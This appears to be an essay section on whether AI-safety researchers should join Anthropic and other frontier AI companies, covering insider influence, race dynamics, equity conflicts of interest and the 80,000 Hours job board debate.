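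Rogero had some sympathy for people who hoped to sound the alarm from inside, but he expected companies to keep their most important secrets for senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and may wait too long for evidence clear enough to persuade outsiders. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a test of part of this argument. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his post on X drew more than 115 million views. The post set out the broad view that AI could end humanity, so a departing employee can reach an enormous audience without revealing a dramatic secret. But attention is easier to get than a change of policy, and Rogero's doubts were mostly about changing policy.

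He was most dismissive of the hope that researchers could steer a company from within. He thought a newcomer would have to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook, push it to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. In his view, safety-minded people had already tried this at OpenAI and lost. Bilal also expects changing a company from within to be harder than applicants think, but points out that OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023. This shows that staff can have power when most of them want the same thing, though a few worried researchers are in a weaker position.

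Shlegeris imagined about ten safety-minded people inside a rushed, unreasonable developer, with perhaps 3% of its computing power for their work. Hatfield-Dodds, though a firm defender of Anthropic, said in a comment collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies* that Shlegeris far overestimated their influence and that a reckless company would probably not give them that much computing power. If he is right, the case for joining depends heavily on Anthropic not being reckless.

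Finally, Rogero criticized the argument that a worried applicant is better than whoever would otherwise get the job. He said it assumes that the applicant will not speed up capabilities more than the alternative hire, will improve safety noticeably and has no better option in policy. A commenter on Bilal's list defended the argument, adding that a worried researcher who turns down the job then competes for scarce funding outside the company. The commenter also expected people who join to adopt some of the company's attitudes, but to change those attitudes a little too.

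A researcher who is easy to replace does less harm by joining, but also less good. Many people apply for these jobs, and Bilal says the next-best candidate may not be much worse. The argument for joining is strongest for someone with rare skills or much stronger convictions than the next-best candidate.

### Race dynamics and the founders' record

Bilal's list does not mention race dynamics, as one reader complained. Remmelt focused on them in his September 2025 post, arguing that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development before the company existed. Much of his evidence came from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, when people thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic helped publish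 the scaling laws, which showed competitors what they could gain from bigger models. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies towards the same approach.

Amodei's defenders could say that someone else would soon have done it. Remmelt replied that Google's head of AI research could not persuade its executives to put that much into language models until ChatGPT frightened them. He guessed that a product like ChatGPT came at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and he gave Amodei's group much of the credit for removing the obstacles.

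Another defence is that slower progress would have let unused computing power build up, so a later developer could have scaled up with less warning. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and Anthropic trustee, thought in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. Remmelt objected that buying chips also encourages manufacturers to make more of them. Neither could measure the net effect.

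The history supports Remmelt's claim that people who cared about safety helped start the race, and Carlsmith accepts that Amodei's work on the early GPT models sped up capabilities. This history is less useful for judging a job offer in 2025. Remmelt called his own post unbalanced, said it was probably not about the work of people who joined later, and agreed that Anthropic had released models less recklessly than OpenAI. An applicant needs to know how much a somewhat stronger Anthropic would speed up its rivals, which depends on how close the competition already is.

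Hatfield-Dodds thinks even non-safety jobs at Anthropic are "a great way to contribute to AI safety". In the thread under Samin's post, he said most people he talked to, including employees of MIRI, thought things would be worse without the company. A MIRI employee asked him to say "some" employees, and another reader noted that he had given few arguments outsiders could assess. Hatfield-Dodds's position depends on Anthropic's success being good in itself, because a capabilities researcher contributes mainly by making Anthropic stronger.

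A commenter in another thread who accepted that premise told an Anthropic employee that doing capabilities work there was probably good for the world but probably not the employee's best option. The commenter thought such work made sense only for altruists whose particular advantage lay in it, perhaps the top 10% or 20% of them.

### A numerical example

One of Rogero's critics argued that if frontier AI companies had even a 20% chance of creating aligned superintelligence, raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another commenter asked what harm might come with that gain. Suppose Anthropic has a 20% chance of solving alignment and nonprofit researchers, given enough time, have an independent 80% chance. A researcher who joins Anthropic improves its odds but may also speed up its model development, which would leave the nonprofits less time.

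If *a* is Anthropic's chance of success and *n* is the outsiders', the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*), which is 84% with these figures. Adding 0.01 percentage points to Anthropic's chance raises the total by only 0.002 points, because Anthropic's success matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail. Lowering the outsiders' chance by one point lowers the total by 0.8 points, because Anthropic makes up for their failure only 20% of the time. So a loss of 0.0025 points from the outsiders' chance cancels the researcher's contribution. In general, the break-even loss is the gain in Anthropic's chance multiplied by (1 − *n*)/(1 − *a*).

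The answer changes if the outsiders are less likely to succeed.

| Outsiders' chance | Chance that someone succeeds | Benefit of adding 0.01 points to Anthropic's chance | Loss to outsiders that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 0.002 points | 0.0025 points |
| 20% | 36% | 0.008 points | 0.01 points |

If the outsiders are at 20%, the same researcher does four times as much good at Anthropic, so they can do four times as much damage outside before it cancels the benefit. People who expect little from nonprofit research should therefore be more willing to join.

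The example leaves out what the researcher would otherwise do. If the same person could instead raise the outsiders' chance by 0.01 points, the total would rise by 0.008 points in either row. That is four times the benefit of joining Anthropic in the first row and the same as the benefit in the second, before counting any harm from faster progress.

Treating the two chances as independent is also unrealistic, since Anthropic and outside researchers read each other's work and could both run out of time. A success by either may not be enough because, as Rogero pointed out, some company would cut corners even with a flawless manual for alignment. The example leaves out both a third company that ignores the solution and a government that halts the race. Most importantly, neither commenter estimated how much one safety researcher speeds up capabilities. Rogero's critic thought the benefits would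 far exceed any such effect if alignment was solvable at a frontier AI company.

### The costs of being inside

Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field vulnerable if Anthropic goes wrong. He accepted that he was adding to the problem by joining, but decided that his particular job was notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else. The harm falls mainly on the community, so each applicant has little reason to consider it, and researchers could end up badly distributed even if many of their individual decisions are sensible.

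Limits on what employees can say publicly seem to vary a lot. Carlsmith negotiated his before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. A less prominent recruit may be less able to negotiate such terms. Several Anthropic employees signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which shows that staff can publicly back positions far from the company's own. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed, he said he was unsure about the statement's requirement of strong public support and might still sign. Bilal warns that employees may find it awkward to praise groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, even if no rule forbids it.

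A recruit's opinions may also change. Bilal expects people's views to drift towards the middle of whatever group they talk to every day, often without their noticing. The executive director of PauseAI US guessed that, at best, one in ten safety researchers who joined would stay useful to the cause. She had earlier looked into placing people sympathetic to wild animals in US government agencies and decided against it, partly because they would probably adopt their employers' values. Another commenter thought that far more than a tenth of the effective altruists who took finance jobs to earn money for charity had kept their values, but admitted to having no data. Those values may also be easier to keep in finance, since working at a bank does not particularly conflict with effective altruism.

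Carlsmith had published his main views before joining Anthropic and plans to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. He would not promise that his opinions would stay the same, because his new colleagues might be right about some things. Outsiders can at least compare his later views with the ones he published.

### Shares and judgement

A LessWrong reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares. The reader argued that someone evaluating Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he weighed it against the good he could do by donating the money, along with freedom, security, his family and the option of funding his own projects. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He said he would accept the shares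 for now and might give them up later.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their shares, they would take a large pay cut and capabilities staff would not, so some good researchers might choose capabilities work instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, but no single employee can arrange that.

An Anthropic employee then wrote that owning shares did not affect their decisions much. The employee had never noticed thinking about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee accepted this as a fair doubt for outsiders to have, and named other pressures that felt much stronger, such as friendships at work and a secure, prestigious job. That is plausible, but it means there are other pressures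 to worry about in addition to the shares.

Promising the money to charity solves only part of the problem. One employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, said that Anthropic matched relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Such a donor gains less personally from a high share price but has an even stronger charitable reason to want one.

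Shares also make it expensive to leave, because employees receive them over time. Coxon resigned two months before any of his would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which made his warning easier to believe. Unvested shares did not keep him at the company, but nobody can count the people who stayed because of theirs.

Selling the shares would end the conflict, but staff had few chances to do so when these threads were written. The employee who had pledged half of their shares had not yet been able to sell any of the rest. An employee who could not sell could become independent only by giving the shares up. Bilal thought shares were a bigger problem at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google DeepMind or Meta because they were harder to sell.

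### Why the chance of catastrophe matters so much

A commenter under Samin's post suspected that the real disagreement was about the probability of catastrophe. If it is low, the world will probably cope, and having a more careful company among the leaders is a clear improvement. If it is very high, every company is on course to cause a catastrophe, and a slightly more careful competitor mostly uses up time that governments need to stop them. Another reader agreed, having come to approve of Anthropic's strategy as their own estimate fell from very high to low.

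However, a person's overall probability of catastrophe does not fully explain whether they join. Carlsmith joined even though his is in double digits, and Hubinger joined partly because he was pessimistic. The important comparison for an applicant is between the reduction in danger from better work inside a company and the reduction from more time.

The two commenters who argued over the 20% figure traced their dispute to this point. Rogero's critic expected successful alignment to look like ordinary deep learning, with researchers closely watching how training shapes a model's behaviour, and thought purely theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail. That view makes a frontier AI company the natural place to work. The other commenter believed the companies were only pretending to work on alignment, and found it odd to expect more of the methods that had created the problem to solve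 it. This commenter admitted knowing more about corporate behaviour than about technical safety, and suspected that many people believed in the companies' approach because it let them take exciting, well-paid jobs without guilt. The critic had heard the same accusation against theorists with pleasant nonprofit jobs, and found it unconvincing in both cases.

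## Should career advisers send people to Anthropic?

Carlsmith went to Anthropic with years of published work on AI risk and terms he had negotiated. Career advisers write for people they don't know, many of whom lack both. 80,000 Hours has grown more cautious about frontier AI companies since 2023, but in November 2026 it was still listing jobs at Anthropic.

### The 2023 review and its critics

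The overall recommendation in Benjamin Hilton's review of careers at leading AI labs, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2023, was "it's complicated". Hilton thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but he wasn't confident enough to say which of them people should or should not work for.

He thought many safety roles could reduce risk, and he was particularly keen on information security, which protects models from theft. He judged that advancing capabilities broadly was probably harmful, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might help. He thought new employees would have little direct effect, so they should usually care more about "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and credentials a job provides. He told readers to avoid some jobs, including marketing, fundraising and making the training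 of very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the company.

One reader pointed out that this advice depended on which company was hiring, and urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated. Hilton agreed that a confident view would be useful but said he didn't have one. Another reader compared the labs to oil companies. Hilton answered that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company, had a good chance of being a huge force for good. A commenter also warned that advisers who send many people to several competing companies could speed up all of them, a problem that individual applicants mostly don't face.

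Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attacked 80,000 Hours' guidance on its own podcast in 2024. He did not object to people taking safety jobs at a lab if they had checked that the safety work was real and would not advance capabilities. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone worried about extinction to build frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence. He guessed that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and told listeners not to join them. He also doubted that people could spend several years at such a company building career capital and leave with their values unchanged.

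Mowshowitz was more lenient about Anthropic. He thought a job there was reasonable to consider for someone who investigated the company personally and would quit immediately if asked to do something harmful. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that the question was not obvious. He said that advisers whose judgement he normally respected disagreed completely, and that some thought it insane *not* to take almost any job at one of these companies.

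Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against junior capabilities jobs. If a new employee would have little direct effect and would mainly gain training, a company further from the frontier can often provide that training with less risk.

In May 2023, Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours to complain that its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about either company. Staff referred him to their articles and removed one listing. He later made the complaint public in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, adding that some of the jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support. Hilton replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that the board listed such roles mainly for this reason. 80,000 Hours then removed one more job.

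### The request to delist OpenAI

The departures from OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024 strengthened the critics' case. On 3 July, Ray Arnold, who posts as Raemon, published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024). He asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising any jobs at OpenAI. He wrote that the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power but delivered far less, had used secret non-disparagement agreements, and had a chief executive who misled its board. Former employees had also told him, some publicly, that its safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

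Raemon didn't think 80,000 Hours should advertise Anthropic jobs either, but he considered that case "somewhat less clear". In an appendix, he guessed that Anthropic and DeepMind listings could stay up with a disclaimer linking to reasons for scepticism, but he left the details for another post.

Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good at OpenAI. They would need an explicit plan, the ability to tell useful safety research from work that mostly improves products, and the ability to keep their own judgement while getting on with the company's leaders. A job board cannot screen for any of this, and it shows the same advertisement to a researcher who has spent years talking to OpenAI staff and to a graduate who has read two articles about AI risk. Raemon therefore didn't mind 80,000 Hours publishing a long article on how to decide whether to work there, even one he disagreed with,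 but he objected to what he called funnelling people into the jobs.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he said the board listed jobs where people could work on important problems or build career capital, sometimes at organisations whose mission he disagreed with, and that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the organisation. Over the previous month he had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that the security jobs were worth filling even if OpenAI was reckless, because the world is better off if its models don't leak.

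Barnes also changed the note beside OpenAI's listings, which had called OpenAI a "leading" company and mentioned only that its safety work was the subject of news stories. By 5 July he had added that 80,000 Hours did not necessarily recommend other jobs there. On 8 August he announced that he had replaced "leading" with "frontier" and "recommend" with "post", and had added a mention of concerns about OpenAI's treatment of employees. He described a smaller change to the notes for Anthropic and DeepMind, which had linked to "considerations" about working at a frontier AI company and now linked to "concerns about doing harm".

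On 19 July Remmelt objected that the board was "still listing 33 Anthropic jobs" although the company had been competing on capabilities for over a year. He did not say how many of the 33 were safety roles. Barnes had justified the cuts by saying he had lost confidence in OpenAI, which was no reason to remove Anthropic's listings. Anthropic's secret non-disparagement terms became public that month. OpenAI had gone further by threatening to take back shares people had already earned, so a harsher warning about OpenAI was defensible, but applicants to Anthropic would still have wanted to know about its terms.

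### Does a listing read as an endorsement?

Barnes's distinction between a job and an employer makes sense, and Carlsmith later relied on it. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter who agreed with it, thought the board should list any job that was plausibly among the best options for the right person, under some reasonable set of values and beliefs.

Readers seem to have used the board less carefully than that. Yonatan Cale wrote that effective altruists, himself included, had regularly treated it as a concrete path to impact despite the disclaimers. The board's slogan encouraged this by describing the jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Almost three weeks after Barnes changed the OpenAI note, another commenter looked for it but couldn't find it.

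Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism, thought 80,000 Hours could hardly avoid seeming to endorse the organisations on its job board, because it did endorse many of them. He suggested one section for employers it was happy to endorse and another for jobs that might be valuable despite the employer. He said he would think better of the existing board if a survey found that fewer than 10% of its users saw a listing as a kind of endorsement. Kaufman said he would favour a similar split if many users turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers. Neither had survey data, but the testimony in the thread supports Cotton-Barratt's view, and Barnes conceded that implied endorsement could be a problem.

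Habryka wanted blunter descriptions rather than separate sections. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it cannot give bad ratings, and recalled the harm done when people relied on what effective altruists said about FTX. He drafted a notice that compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful. Cotton-Barratt thought this bluntness could turn small disputes into large ones. He wrote a gentler version that kept the tobacco comparison and added that thoughtful people disagreed about whether to slow AI down.

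Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that nothing in Cotton-Barratt's paragraph distinguished OpenAI from Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would keep a separate passage on OpenAI's conduct. This means a job board should put a warning about building dangerous technology beside every frontier AI company's jobs, however honest the company is, and add a warning about broken promises only if the company's record warrants it.

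### Who needs a job board to find Anthropic?

A commenter named Elizabeth asked whom 80,000 Hours' listings for OpenAI jobs were meant to help. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone who learned of its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be good at them. A listing could also sway someone who already knew about the job and was hesitating, but she thought this would be mainly because 80,000 Hours' reputation would make OpenAI look better. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not otherwise think of applying.

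Kaufman largely conceded this point. He thought listing OpenAI's safety jobs did little harm, but he said he didn't object to dropping them, since the right people almost certainly knew about them already. That argument was somewhat weaker for Anthropic, which was less famous in 2024, but nearly everyone qualified for its alignment teams must have known about it.

Employers also filter out some applicants. In *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes explains that applicants with great credentials often fail because the roles on the board require "high context" in AI safety or effective altruism. This makes an uninformed reader less likely to get the job. But a company has little reason to select for the ability to resist it, which is the quality Raemon cared about most.

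People who know the field can also be badly informed about a particular employer. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* doubted that many people could get hired for safety research at OpenAI without having heard about its troubles. Another replied that plenty of people knew there had been "drama" but didn't know the details. A good warning could help these people even if the job listing itself told them nothing new.

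### Replaceability and the meaning of a safety job

JackM repeated the argument that someone less safety-conscious would take the job anyway, and added that removing the listings would barely slow OpenAI down because talented machine learning researchers were plentiful. Raemon answered that OpenAI was good at choosing competent people and steering them into harmful work. He reasoned that someone who gets an offer is probably a little better than the runner-up, so the company gains slightly by hiring them. He thought the average effect of joining was slightly harmful but close to zero.

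Both arguments depend on what the job is, because a more able recruit adds to whatever harm or good the work does. The board therefore has to be able to tell harmful jobs from real safety work.

Raemon pointed to an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher and guessed, with 60% confidence, that the job was closer to capabilities work, with alignment in name only. Barnes relied more on the description of the team, which he did not expect to be a straightforward lie. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. These tests are sensible, but they can be applied only after people have taken the jobs. They may also miss useful research that a company keeps private.

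On LessWrong, one defender of the OpenAI job listings said they would be shocked if the company pushed people hired for that job into capabilities research against their will, and cited recent papers as real attempts at safety research. Another commenter had heard of OpenAI staff being heavily pressured to make their safety work useful for products. Anthropic's listings raise a similar problem, because its "alignment capabilities" research can also make models easier to sell.

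### How much leverage do advisers have?

Ben Millwood doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about a listing, and thought the job board should do whatever had the best direct consequences. Raemon agreed that 80,000 Hours had no real bargaining power. He cared more about how the listings affected the community's understanding of which work counted as safety.

Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, argued that effective altruists should stigmatise work at OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and "even Anthropic" to make recruitment and funding harder. He said they couldn't do this while also endorsing the companies. Such a campaign needs a simple message, so it would be hard to combine with a job board that recommends selected roles. It would also turn away the few people Raemon thought might do good inside. Rogero's blanket "No" in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* has the same drawback,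 but an adviser can give that answer without knowing anything about the reader.

The critics had more influence over 80,000 Hours than over OpenAI. Barnes began rewriting the note within two days of Raemon's post, and in August thanked him and other commenters for prompting improvements.

80,000 Hours also had a possible conflict of interest. In a footnote to its 2023 review, it named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. Moskovitz, who helped to fund Open Philanthropy, had also invested in Anthropic. His investment is a reason to want clear criteria for the listings, though it doesn't show that money influenced them.

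### The revised review

80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to rewrite its review because the past year had made it more worried about frontier AI companies. 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) posted the new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, on the EA Forum on 30 August. The verdict was still "it's complicated", but the advice had changed. They now wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at these companies probably sped up progress towards dangerous systems. They thought it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly did this, though they allowed exceptions. They told readers to avoid capabilities research, sales, communications and operations unless they trusted a company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about it.

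In July, a commenter had complained that the old version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* buried the danger in a list of pros and cons. The first drawback it listed was that jobs could be "extremely competitive to enter". The new version listed the risk of contributing to extremely harmful AI first.

80,000 Hours still thought some safety, policy and security roles were probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere. It argued that people in these roles could reduce risk even if their employer was making the world more dangerous. But it warned that, during hiring, companies had reportedly suggested that applicants for these roles try out for other jobs. It also rejected arguments like JackM's, writing that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done.

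The revision was more favorable to Anthropic than to its rivals. 80,000 Hours credited Anthropic's scaling policy with influencing other companies, and noted that AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the highest overall score. It raised particular concerns about OpenAI, including the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and the computing power that the superalignment team did not receive. But it expected commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, and told readers to look for actions that required sacrifice instead of relying on what employees believed.

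### Anthropic's listings in 2026

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) was still essentially the August 2024 text on the organisation's website in September 2026. It described the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and suggested that they might build highly powerful, general AI within "the next few decades". It still gave the creation of Anthropic's scaling policy as an example of good influence, seven months after Anthropic had rewritten the policy's central commitment. 80,000 Hours did warn readers that the article might become outdated quickly.

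The 80,000 Hours job board was more up to date. On 24 November 2026 it listed 38 open roles at Anthropic, all in safety, policy or security. 80,000 Hours said it was confident in recommending only the safety and security roles. The restriction Barnes had applied to OpenAI in 2024 therefore now covered Anthropic as well.

The warning had also become much harsher. 80,000 Hours wrote that frontier companies were speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and that people could rapidly lose control as a result. "We think this is gambling with our future," it added. It told readers to take a safety role only if they were confident that the role would do more for safety than their other options, and had tested their case on other people, such as 80,000 Hours' own advisers.

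This warning goes further than the disclaimer Raemon suggested for Anthropic in 2024, and readers are asked to do some of the checking that he thought a job board could not do for them. But readers can still skip the warning and apply, and those who follow the link to the full review will find older, milder advice.

Other advisers present these jobs differently. In 2026, the *Opportunities Board*, an effective altruist site, listed a product manager's job on Anthropic's safeguards team with a salary of $305,000 to $385,000. It listed the job's "routes to impact" as "Direct high impact on an important cause".
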